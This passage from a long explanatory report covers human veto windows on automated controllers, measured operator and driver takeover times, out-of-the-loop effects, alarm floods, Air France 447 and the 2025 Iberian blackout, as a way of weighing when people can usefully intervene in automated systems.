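For example, a controller might relieve an overloaded line by cutting a power station's output. Suppose the line can withstand the overload long enough for a five-minute veto window, 2% of the proposals are wrong, and a wrong one costs £500,000 because another area needed the power. Given unlimited time, the operator would recognise 80% of the wrong proposals. With the response times used earlier (a median of 60 seconds and σ of 0.8), 98% of responses arrive within five minutes, so c is about 0.80 × 0.98, or 0.78. The window therefore saves an average of 0.02 × 0.78 × £500,000, or £7,800, per proposal.

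Suppose five minutes of extra heating costs £1,000 in wear and risk, and the operator vetoes 1% of the right proposals, at £200,000 per veto. Wrong vetoes then cost £1,960 on average, so the window costs £2,960 in total, much less than it saves.

If the controller improved until fewer than about one in 130 of its proposals were wrong, and the other numbers stayed the same, the operator's own mistakes and the delay would cause more harm than the operator prevents by catching the controller's errors.

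If the cost of waiting rises at a constant rate and wrong vetoes are equally common at every window length, the best window in this example is a little over four minutes. After that, each extra second costs more than it saves, because few operators who haven't responded by then are about to respond. A 20-second window would be worse than none, because it would save about £680 per proposal but cost about £2,030, mostly from wrong vetoes.

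The Nordic plan sheds load automatically in five steps between 48.8 and 48.0 Hz. In the example where the frequency falls by 0.83 Hz per second, it passes through all five steps in just under a second. If each step had a one-second veto window, the frequency would already be below the last step when the first window closed.

With the same response times, an operator has less than a one in six million chance of responding within a second. If wrongly disconnecting customers costs £10 million, waiting that second would save less than £2 per activation on average, even if every activation were wrong. If the wait raised the chance of a £1 billion blackout by one in a thousand, it would cost £1 million on average. People therefore have to make any judgements about load shedding beforehand, when they choose its settings.

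The hardest number to estimate is c, because it depends on how many other proposals the operator is handling. *Agent-Native Applications (2026)*, a paper on software built around AI agents, notes that reviews can get worse when requests are too frequent or come under time pressure. A company that puts a veto window on every minor action may therefore lower c for the important ones. Reviewing also takes effort, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists among the factors that determine whether intervention is feasible. W should include any harm from what the operator isn't watching in the meantime.

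### Where the calculation fails

All of these calculations assume that someone knows when the problem becomes detectable. A slow leak or a drifting sensor may stay below the alarm threshold for hours, and by the time the alarm sounds, most of the time between the fault and the harm may have passed. In a nuclear plant, the cue to act isn't always an alarm. The NRC points out that operators may learn that they need to act only when they reach a particular step in a written procedure, so starting the procedure late also delays the cue.

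Sometimes the control room has no measurement at all. Bell recommends that NESO have reliable real-time measurements or estimates of power flow at every point where the transmission grid supplies a local network, and reliable data on the small generators connected there. Without them, a control room could miss early signs of a problem on a local network.

The point of no return is often harder to determine than the start of the time budget. In an NRC example, operators need a median of 20 minutes and have a median of 30 minutes available. For the same operator speed, the chance of being late depends on the assumptions about the time available. If the 30 minutes are treated as exact, the chance is about 1 in 7,700. If the time available is uncertain, with a 95th percentile of 35 minutes, the chance rises to about 1 in 340, or to 1 in 40 with a differently shaped distribution for the same uncertainty.

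On a grid, the deadline can also move during the event. The frequency formula gives only the initial rate of fall, and the disturbance can then disconnect more generation. Bell is concerned about small generators whose protection disconnects them when the frequency changes quickly or the voltage shifts. Bell also questions whether Britain's load shedding would still prevent a collapse on a grid with little inertia, because disconnecting a local network cuts off its generators as well as its customers. If it would not, the point of no return comes before the frequency falls to the 48.8 Hz threshold. A frequency calculation may also miss a danger such as excessive voltage, and Bell wants NESO's lessons from the Iberian blackout to cover it.

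Finally, several alarms can arrive at once. With the same operator and a budget of 300 seconds, the response to a single alarm is late 2% of the time. If two alarms arrive together and the operator handles them in turn, the response to the second is late about 10% of the time. With three alarms, the response to the third is late roughly a quarter of the time. These figures assume that the operator works as fast with three alarms sounding as with one, and takes them in a sensible order.

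Planners sometimes accept this risk on purpose. NESO recommended against paying to cover every simultaneous event because, according to Ofgem, it estimated that covering them, along with some related risks, would double its spending on the fast reserve that counters a falling frequency. That can be reasonable, but it depends on knowing how often such events occur, and events that look independent may share a cause. Bell gives the example of smart electricity tariffs, which could lead many appliances to switch on at once when the price changes. The suggested remedy is a small random delay for each appliance.

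## How quickly and how well people take over

The 60-second median response time in the lateness calculation was only an illustration. Researchers have measured actual response times, mostly in experiments where a driver takes over from a self-driving car. Nearly all of these experiments record when the driver first touches the controls, but a quick response is a poor indicator of whether the driver understands the situation by then.

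### How fast people react

The quickest responses come from laboratory tests in which someone waits for a lamp to light and then presses a button. This takes about 0.2 seconds. If any of several lamps might light, each with its own button, the person also has to choose. The psychologist William Hick found in 1952 that the time then grows with the logarithm of the number of lamps:

reaction time = b × log₂(n + 1)

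Here n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant. If b is 0.2 seconds, the predicted reaction time is 0.2 seconds with one lamp and about 0.7 seconds with ten. Participants know in advance what each lamp means and which button goes with it. An operator facing an unexpected alarm usually has to work out both, so the laboratory figures are only a lower limit on the operator's reaction time.

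Taking over a car is a more realistic task. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. They defined take-over time as the time from the car's request, or from the hazard if the car gave no warning, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds across 520 experimental conditions, but the averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At the slow end, the car counted down from 60 seconds, so drivers had no reason to hurry.

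The researchers also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which shows more clearly what causes the differences.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| A long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device beforehand | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Watching or reading something, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
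| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| A sound or vibration instead of a visual signal alone | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies.

The first row makes it hard to treat takeover time as a fixed human quantity. People take over more slowly when they have more time, because they use the extra seconds to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A designer who adds five seconds to the time budget should therefore expect, and want, people to use some of that time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a short takeover time is not necessarily a good design target.

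People do better on their second takeover, which suggests that many published averages are too optimistic. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, which gave many of them a good idea of what was coming. In ordinary use, the first request to take over might come only after months.

Average takeover times also obscure the drivers most likely to crash. Conditions with longer average times also had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), and the averages excluded drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate crash risk, which depends on rare cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

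Newer reviews have not produced a single figure either. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and reports data on 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The average takeover time ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds across manufacturers and was 1.14 seconds overall. These takeovers were much faster than those in the simulators, but most of the drivers were test drivers whose job was to watch the road.

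The studies that recommended a time budget proposed between 5 and 15 seconds. By the reviewers' calculation, drivers in these studies took over in 2.65 seconds on average, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds after that. Reacting therefore took less than a third of the time that researchers thought drivers needed. Liang and colleagues add that a budget can be too long, because a driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early request for a false alarm.

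Sekadakis and Yannis's *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, found that shorter takeover times went with harsher acceleration and swerving, less steady lane-keeping and moderately more crashes. The speed may not be the cause, since a sudden hazard makes drivers respond both quickly and violently. The two meta-analyses also disagree about some influences on takeover time. Heavier traffic went with faster takeovers in the newer one and slower takeovers in the older one, which is a reason to be cautious about applying any single effect to a new setting.

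### Taking control without understanding

The engineer Mica Endsley divides awareness of a situation into three levels: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means, and projecting what will happen next. A driver can grab the wheel before getting past the first level.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) describes an experiment on how people take over from a self-driving car. In two driving simulators, 97 people used a phone, read, did puzzles, ate or drank while the car drove itself along a motorway. After two to four minutes, the car asked them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared. Average takeover times were about 3 to 5 seconds, but individual times ranged from 0.70 seconds for someone drinking water to 24.40 seconds for someone reading a magazine.

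Many of the drivers who took over had not finished with what they were doing. Some steered with a pen still in their hand, and others kept glancing at a game still playing music on the passenger seat. Eye-tracking showed that the drivers looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked the mirrors.

The two sites differed in how drivers took control, which may matter for handoff design. At one, drivers took control by touching the wheel or pedals, and only 12% of those who had been playing a game on a handheld phone had fully put it aside. At the other, drivers had to say "Ready to drive" before a researcher gave them control, and the figure was 83%. Having to say they are ready may prompt people to get ready. But only 24 drivers took part at the second site, and the simulators differed in other ways, so this explanation needs a proper test.

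Experiments that test understanding directly give much longer times. The Department for Transport cites a 2017 study by Lu and colleagues in which people watched clips of traffic on a three-lane road and then reconstructed the positions of the cars. They needed between 7 and 20 seconds of viewing to do this adequately, and 20 seconds or more to judge how fast the other cars were moving relative to their own.

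Takeovers on ships are slower, and the captain's role resembles that of an operator on call. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 master mariners, who are qualified to captain large ships. A captain is often elsewhere on board when the officer on watch calls for help. The researchers argue that, from the captain's point of view, the ship has been running autonomously until then.

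On average, the captains estimated that they would need 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes. Experience made practically no difference to the estimates.

The captains also described their most stressful call. On average, they took 3.1 minutes to take over and had 8.1 minutes available. The captains gave these times from memory, and people are bad at judging how long things took in an emergency. The averages also don't show how often a captain arrived too late, because they don't show which calls had little time to spare.

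In those stressful cases, 27 of 37 captains said the officer's handover was effective. Only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms, and 11 called them ineffective. An officer can tell the captain what has already been tried, for example, or which instrument looks wrong. Wróbel and colleagues point out that a person taking over from an automated ship would initially have only the automation's messages to go on.

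None of these times transfers directly to a control room. A driver sees the hazard through the windscreen and has two main responses, braking and steering. An operator sees measurements and alarms, has to infer what is wrong with equipment that may be a hundred kilometres away, and may need to phone someone before anything happens. But the operator also has written procedures, training and often a colleague to ask.

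The directions of the effects are more likely to carry over from drivers to grid operators than the measured times. An operator who is busy with another task, has never had to take over before, or is warned only by a change of colour on a screen will probably be slower too. But the drivers' 2.7 seconds covers little more than noticing and touching the controls. A grid company that wants a figure for diagnosis has to time its own operators on its own faults, preferably without telling them which fault is coming.

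### How much time engineers allow

Engineers and regulators can't wait for perfect measurements, so they make allowances. The allowances differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Setting | Time allowed | What the person must do | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car, UN Regulation 157 | 10 seconds | Take the controls | The car keeps driving, then stops itself |
| Process plant alarm | Worked out for each alarm; often at least 10 minutes | Notice, diagnose and correct the problem | A trip or relief valve may still act if the operator fails |
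| Nuclear plant, ANSI/ANS-58.8 | 5 to 20 minutes for diagnosis, then about a minute per control | Diagnose the event and carry out a safety action | Automatic safety systems keep the plant safe |

The nuclear figures come from older editions of an American Nuclear Society standard that sets how soon a safety analysis may count on an operator's action. For the most severe events, designers must assume that operators need at least 20 minutes to finish the diagnosis. Crews can and often do act sooner, but designers can't rely on that, so anything the plant needs within those 20 minutes has to be automatic.

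In chemical plants and refineries, the time allowed for operators to respond depends on the process. Under the American alarm standard, ISA-18.2, engineers work out the time available for each alarm instead of using a universal figure. Many companies won't count an alarm as a layer of protection unless the operator has about ten minutes to respond.

EEMUA 191, a British guide to alarm systems, recommends limits on how many alarms compete for an operator's time. Its benchmarks class one alarm every ten minutes as acceptable in steady running, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset as manageable. Allowing ten minutes per alarm is sensible only if the operator doesn't have many other alarms to deal with in the same period.

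The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping on motorways, depend largely on how far ahead a car can detect trouble, and no sensor can give a driver 20 minutes' notice of a broken-down lorry. The regulation at first limited these cars to 60 km/h, at which a car covers 167 metres in ten seconds. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, which increases the distance to 361 metres.

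The regulation can allow so little time because the car doesn't have to rely on the driver. If nobody takes over, the car stops itself, and if the fault is severe it can begin stopping immediately. Drivers in the British experiment didn't know about the ten-second limit, and some exceeded it. On the road, those drivers' cars would have begun to stop.

Each allowance therefore reflects how long the automation can keep the system safe, as well as how fast people are. A water company couldn't justify giving its operators ten seconds just because drivers get ten seconds, unless its pumps could also stop safely on their own.

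### Why operators fall out of the loop

Most of the takeover times so far come from people who were doing something else while a machine worked, but operators are supposed to be watching it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process control, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are bad at watching machines and that automation makes them worse at it.

Bainbridge wrote that designers automate because they consider the operator unreliable, but they leave the operator with whatever they couldn't work out how to automate. That includes taking over when the automation fails, which may be the hardest task in the plant. The operator also has to check that the automation is working properly, yet after about half an hour people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. If the company chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the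 operator, the operator may have no good way to tell when the computer makes a bad one.

Bainbridge distinguished two things that operators lose, one of which is knowledge of what the process is currently doing. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person called in by an alarm does not get that preparation.

Operators can also lose skill. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to its target with a few well-timed actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate. An expert who has spent several years only monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Because automation usually fails when something unusual is happening, the operator who takes over needs more skill than usual.

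Endsley and Esin Kiris tested the loss of current knowledge in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. The help ranged from none to the system deciding for them. The system then failed, and participants had to decide unaided.

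People who had relied on full automation took longer to decide after the failure. They perceived the facts of the situation about as well as people who had worked manually, but understood them less well. This loss of understanding was smaller with partial automation, which left people some part in the decision. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the switch from actively working on a problem to passively watching someone else solve it. This suggests that putting more data on an operator's screen won't fully solve the problem, because the operator may see all of it without thinking about it.

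Linda Onnasch and colleagues analysed 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014). As the degree of automation rose, people had less work and performed better in routine operation, but they were less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

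For an operator with an overheating line, this would favour a system that shows which power stations affect the overload over one that recommends cutting a particular station by 150 MW. But the first system is slower and somewhat less helpful in routine operation. If failures are rare and mild, a company could reasonably choose the second.

It is uncertain how well the pattern holds for professionals, because many of the experiments used students and simplified tasks. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning tested licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator and did not find the expected trade-off (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Real crews share the work, follow procedures and know their plant, any of which might protect them. Bainbridge's argument explains how operators can fall out of the loop, but it doesn't predict how much this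 will affect a particular crew.

### Too many alarms

An operator who has been out of the loop relies on alarms to work out what has happened, but in a serious failure the alarms may make this harder. One fault triggers others, each with its own alarm, and these later alarms push the one for the original cause off the screen. ISA-18.2 treats more than ten new alarms in ten minutes for one operator as a flood.

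Alarms came much faster than that before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in July 1994. According to the Health and Safety Executive, which investigated, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes. That is one every 2.4 seconds, or more than twelve times the flood rate for each operator, and nobody could have read them all, let alone acted on them.

The upset had begun about five hours earlier, after an electrical storm. Liquid was building up in a vessel because an outlet valve was shut, though the control system showed it as open. The operators had plenty of time by any of the allowances above. But no display let them compare the flow into the vessel with the flow out, and the investigators criticised the system for raising too many alarms and prioritising them poorly.

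Removing alarms that need no response is probably the cheapest improvement for most control rooms. It also makes the response-time calculation more believable, because the calculation usually starts by assuming that the operator notices the alarm. It wouldn't have corrected the false valve reading, though.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigators, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 a.m. About one second later, the co-pilot who was flying announced that he had the controls.

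This was an excellent takeover by the standards of the driving experiments, but he also pulled the nose up. In less than a minute, the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It then fell until it hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The airspeed readings were valid again within about a minute of the first fault. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain, who had been resting, returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection. The BEA found that none of the three pilots recognised the stall, so they never tried to recover from it.

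The aircraft's signals made this harder. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle to the air and silenced the stall warning. The warning stopped when the stall was at its deepest and started again when the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response. The A330's computers normally prevent a pilot from stalling it, but they had dropped that protection when the airspeed readings failed, so the aircraft behaved differently from the way the pilots were used to. The co-pilots had no training in flying manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings.

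The crew had less than four minutes to save the aircraft, because recovering from a stall uses up height, and it isn't clear when recovery became impossible. In the first half-minute, holding the existing pitch and engine power would probably have been enough. But the crew struggled because they misunderstood what the aircraft was doing, not because they reacted slowly. Each new action followed from that misunderstanding, and the extra minutes didn't correct it.

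Being out of the loop is only part of the explanation. The pilots were flying at night near storms, the warnings were confusing, and they had not practised for this failure. One accident can't show how much each factor contributed, but it does show that a trained crew can have a few minutes and still not work out what is wrong.

### Asking before handing over

The way a machine hands over a task might help people keep track. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a report in a US Army laboratory's 2026 series, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues tested two features of the handoff. They had 24 Army aviators do four tasks at once on a desktop simulator: watch warning lights, answer radio calls, keep a moving circle on a target and manage fuel tanks. When a model's estimate of an aviator's workload crossed a threshold, the automation could take over one of the tasks and hand it back when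 the workload fell.

In the voluntary version, the system suggested a change and the aviator approved or rejected it. In the forced version, the system took tasks and returned them on its own. The researchers also varied the display. The "transparent" display had an extra panel showing the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching, which the "opaque" one lacked. Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of the four combinations, and the simulator occasionally paused so the aviator could answer questions about the situation.

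| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The aviators' comprehension was clearly better with voluntary handoffs. They also did better on the radio task and spent less time checking the fuel task while it was automated, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-founded trust. However, their perception was slightly worse.

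Some of the gain in comprehension may come from the questions used to measure it. One asked which tasks had been automated during the previous round, which is easier to remember if you switched them over yourself. Knowing who has control is still useful, especially since in some handoffs neither side has the task, but it is less useful than understanding why a process is failing.

The results on transparency are hard to interpret because the published data only partly support the report's findings. The report concludes that the extra panel raised workload and reduced awareness, and recommends leaving it out when pilots are busy. Comprehension was somewhat lower with the panel, but the aviators rated their workload at about 60 out of 100 under all four combinations. The published averages for projection are higher with the panel, although the report claims the opposite. This evidence is too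 weak to justify removing explanations from a control room.

The study doesn't cover emergencies, either. Nothing went badly wrong in the simulator, and the automation could wait for an answer. Voluntary handoffs make most sense for tasks where waiting does little harm. Deciding when an AI should ask for help is another problem.

### Whether practice helps

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift, and giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. Some evidence now supports both remedies.

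Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested a short return to manual control in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems* (1996). Participants used an earlier version of the kind of simulator the Army used, with an automated system handling the engine task. Those who took over that task for ten minutes in the middle of the session were afterwards better at noticing faults that the automation missed. Because the benefit was in monitoring, manual control may help keep operators in the loop as well as preserve their skill.

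Practice preserves the skills that people exercise. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off the automation in stages. The pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even among those who seldom flew manually. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Practising only hand-flying on a clear day would therefore be a mistake, because it exercises the skills that these pilots had kept. An infrastructure operator would make a similar mistake by practising opening and closing valves while a computer still does the diagnosis.

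Manual control also has drawbacks. A person is usually less precise than the controller, and a mistake on a live system affects customers. Manual control is also possible only in loops slow enough for a person to run. Operators could take turns planning a reservoir's levels or choosing bids for the Nordic dispatch, but they could not practise doing a protection relay's job, because it acts too fast.

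Simulators let operators practice handling rare failures without endangering customers. Driving experiments show that people who have taken over even once before do so about a second faster, although they don't show how long the benefit lasts or whether the driver understands more. The main weakness of simulator training is that trainees often know what is coming. In another experiment by Casner and colleagues, *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), 18 airline pilots handled stalls and other emergencies well when the events unfolded as in their regular training, but responded more slowly and less consistently when the same emergencies came unexpectedly.

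That is a good reason to vary the fault, hide it among ordinary work and sometimes run a session with no fault. Instructors should also stop the simulation and ask operators what they think is wrong, because an operator can restore the correct reading while misdiagnosing the fault. Recording both the response time and the explanation would give a company its own figures for the time-budget calculation.

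Even a good simulator contains only faults its designers can model. Bainbridge saw this limit in 1983 and concluded that operators need general strategies for diagnosis as well as drills for particular faults. They might learn to check an indicated valve position against the flow through the pipe, or to hold a stable setting while they find out which measurement to believe. Both strategies could have helped in the accidents described here, though neither works if the system changes faster than the operator can check it.

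## Grid failures in which operators acted too late

On 28 April 2025, voltage on the Spanish grid rose faster than operators could act. It started to climb steeply only a minute and a half before mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 p.m. The blackout affected more than 50 million people and lasted 16 hours in some regions. Spain had equipment that could have helped hold the voltage down, but much of it was off, and only an operator could switch it on.

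ENTSO-E set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate. In its final report of March 2026, the panel named no single cause. Manual switching was one of several, but it is an unusually clear case of a human step inside a process that was speeding up.

### Two oscillations

The trouble started half an hour before the collapse, when power and voltage in Spain and Portugal swung up and down every 1.6 seconds between 12:03 and 12:08. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the panel's findings, the swings came from converters in southern Spain. Converters are the power electronics through which solar plants and batteries feed the grid. From 12:19 to 12:22, large areas of the European grid swung against each other in a slower oscillation, every five seconds.

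Operators can change the conditions that let such fast swings grow, though nobody can cancel the swings by hand. Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission grid, had agreed on a procedure for this with its French counterpart. Both oscillations died away after the Spanish operators cut exports to France, reconnected 11 transmission lines and set a direct-current link to France to carry a fixed amount of power.

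Unfortunately, reconnecting lines also raises the voltage, as *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) points out, and cutting exports can do the same. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, give the equations. Simplified, the reactive power that a line absorbs is

reactive power absorbed = X × I² − B × V²

where I is the current in the line, V is its voltage, and X and B are constants of the line. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power. In a lightly loaded one the second term is larger, so the line produces reactive power and pushes the voltage up.

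Suppose one line carries all the current between two towns, and an operator connects an identical line beside it. Each line now carries half the current and absorbs a quarter as much in the first term. Together, the two lines absorb half as much in that term as the single line did, but their combined second term is twice as large. Cutting exports also reduces I but doesn't change the second term.

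The panel considers the measures successful against the oscillations. But the American research institute EPRI, in its *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), estimated that damping was close to zero during the oscillations and concluded that the operators had treated the symptoms while the underlying problem remained. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both have an interest in who is blamed.

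### Why some reactors were off

A shunt reactor is a large coil that absorbs reactive power, which lowers the voltage around it. Its absorption rises with the square of the voltage, so it absorbs 21% more when the voltage is 10% higher. But a reactor can only be connected or disconnected, and in Spain an operator decides when to do either.

Connected reactors lower the voltage, so operators disconnected some when it briefly fell too low during the oscillations. This was sensible given the readings they had. They later connected reactors again, which helped steady the voltage until 12:32, according to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's briefing on its findings. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected.

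The operators had about ten minutes between the end of the second oscillation and the final voltage rise. This was by far their best chance to connect the remaining reactors, but little on their screens made the task seem urgent. The oscillations had stopped, and by 12:32 the voltage on the 400 kV grid had settled below 420 kV, the top of the normal European range.

The Spanish operators were also busy. EPRI counts more than a hundred manual actions that affected voltage that morning, mostly switching reactors and lines. Control rooms typically have software that checks whether the grid could survive the next fault, but it may run only every five or ten minutes. An operator who switches equipment more often than that changes the grid again before seeing the effect of the last change. It isn't known to what extent this happened, because according to EPRI, no published report documents which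 tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed.

### Eighty-one seconds

The table shows the final sequence, as Power Magazine and ENTSO-E give it.

| Time | Event | Seconds since the rise began |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts rising quickly as large renewable plants begin to cut output, by about 500 MW over 48 seconds | 0 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW of generation | 57 |
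| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 MW) | 76 |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect (928 MW) | 77 to 78 |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | 79 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | 81 |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects | 84 |

The second group of plants disconnected 19 seconds after the first trip, and the third only about one second after that. The disconnections sped up because each one made the next more likely.

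Most of Spain's renewable plants ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to the power they generated, regardless of voltage. Many were absorbing reactive power. Albustami and Taha calculate that when these plants cut their output by 500 MW, the grid lost about 100 megavars (Mvar) of reactive power absorption. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing another 165 Mvar, which the grid lost at once when the transformer tripped. The voltage rose further, more plants disconnected to protect their equipment, and the grid lost their absorption too.

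The operator used to illustrate the time budget, with a median response of 60 seconds, would have missed the 57-second deadline slightly more than half the time. With only the 19 seconds after Granada, the same operator would have been late 92% of the time. Both figures understate how often the operator would have been late, because they assume a single response that starts the moment the voltage begins to rise. Connecting several reactors would have taken longer. Albustami and Taha report that the panel concluded manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

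The operators' voltage readings also gave them little warning. When the Granada transformer tripped, the 400 kV grid was at 417.9 kV, still within the normal range. But the relays that disconnect a plant often measure the voltage on the plant's own side of a transformer. The transformer's ratio can be adjusted, typically after a deliberate delay of 30 to 120 seconds per step. If the grid voltage rises before the ratio is adjusted, the voltage on the plant's side may be too high. Operators in the control room generally don't see that voltage, so they could have watched an acceptable reading until the cascade began.

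Spain's rules left little room for error after that. They allowed the 400 kV grid to reach 435 kV at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The highest permitted voltage was therefore at most 5 kV below the level at which plants could properly disconnect.

### How much the reactors mattered

Accounts differ on how strongly the panel worded its recommendation. According to Power Magazine's summary, grid companies should replace manual activation of shunt reactors with automatic control. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), they should analyse such situations in detail and consider a common European approach where appropriate. A company could follow the second version without automating anything, and the panel's recommendations are voluntary in either case.

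In its reply to the panel's report, Red Eléctrica (2026) says a root cause was that generators did not control voltage as the rules required. The company had earlier maintained that enough power stations were connected that day to provide dynamic voltage control (Red Eléctrica, 2025). A generator's voltage regulator adjusts continuously, typically within a few hundred milliseconds, whereas a reactor adds or removes a fixed block of absorption.

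The panel found that in the last 38 seconds only dynamic control by generators, direct-current links or fast power electronics could have limited the voltage. But an automatic switch could have started connecting reactors soon after 12:32:00, before any plant had tripped. The switch might also have reconnected them sooner after the oscillations, when there was more time.

Automatic switching of reactors would have needed a carefully chosen delay. With a delay of a second or two, it could have connected and disconnected reactors in step with the five-second swings, while a delay of a minute would have made it as late as a human operator. A delay between these looks feasible, but reactors alone might not have been enough. The panel's simulations showed that a larger margin of reactive power, which could have come from several kinds of equipment, could have prevented the cascade.

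Conventional power stations were one possible source of reactive power control. Spanish rules required the larger ones to absorb or produce reactive power according to a formula, and the service counted as delivered if 9 of 12 samples in an hour met the requirement. The rules set no response time, and missing the target had no financial consequence. Several stations fell short of the 9-of-12 standard on the morning of the blackout, but the panel did not decide whether they had broken the rules, since some may have had exemptions.

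Red Eléctrica's operators relied on power stations to supply reactive power, but pv magazine reports that they had no live display of the gap between what the grid needed and what generators supplied. Red Eléctrica calculated the required amounts only afterwards, for payments and monthly reports.

Some plants also disconnected when they should have stayed on. Red Eléctrica counts at least nine incorrect disconnections and points out that operators plan for the grid to survive any single failure, not nine. The exact number is uncertain. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying it could not establish why some plants tripped because their owners had no fault recordings.

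Red Eléctrica insists that it did not fail. It cites simulations by panel members from outside the company, in which the blackout did not happen when power stations absorbed more reactive power. The power companies' side blames Red Eléctrica. EPRI notes that fewer voltage-controlling units were scheduled that day than on any other day of 2025, and Strategic Energy's *"The blackout could have been prevented," states the latest aelėc report* (2025) describes a study for the companies' association that was more critical of the grid company. The two sides largely agree that the grid absorbed too little reactive power but disagree about who should have absorbed more. The panel's remit did not include liability.

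Earlier warnings might help operators more than faster switching. Albustami and Taha propose software that estimates the voltage at each plant's relay and checks whether one more event would start a chain of trips. In simulations, including one on a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the mechanism of the blackout, the software flagged every event that led to further trips within the relays' response time. Such a warning between 12:22 and 12:32 could have prompted operators to connect more reactors while they still had minutes to do it. The software needs the relay settings, or at least their limits, and the panel had trouble getting such data even after the blackout.

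### Load shedding designed for another problem

Once enough generation had been lost, the frequency fell and automatic load shedding cut off customers in both countries. It worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse.

In Spain, high voltage caused the shortage of generation. Removing demand can raise voltage because it leaves the lines more lightly loaded, and EPRI warns that load shedding can sometimes make an overvoltage worse. The panel recommended updating load-shedding schemes to recognise fast changes in voltage.

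Extra inertia would not have prevented the collapse either. In the panel's simulations, the grids of Spain and Portugal still fell out of step with the rest of Europe, because the loss of so many generators weakened the forces that keep the grids synchronized. Inertia slows a fall in frequency, which gives more time to respond, but the frequency fell late in this sequence.

The direct-current link shows how a decision can remain in effect after the problem it addressed has passed. Operators had fixed the link's power to calm the oscillations, and Red Eléctrica says this setting has worked well for that purpose for years. In the last seconds, the link was still exporting that fixed amount even though Spain was severely short of power.

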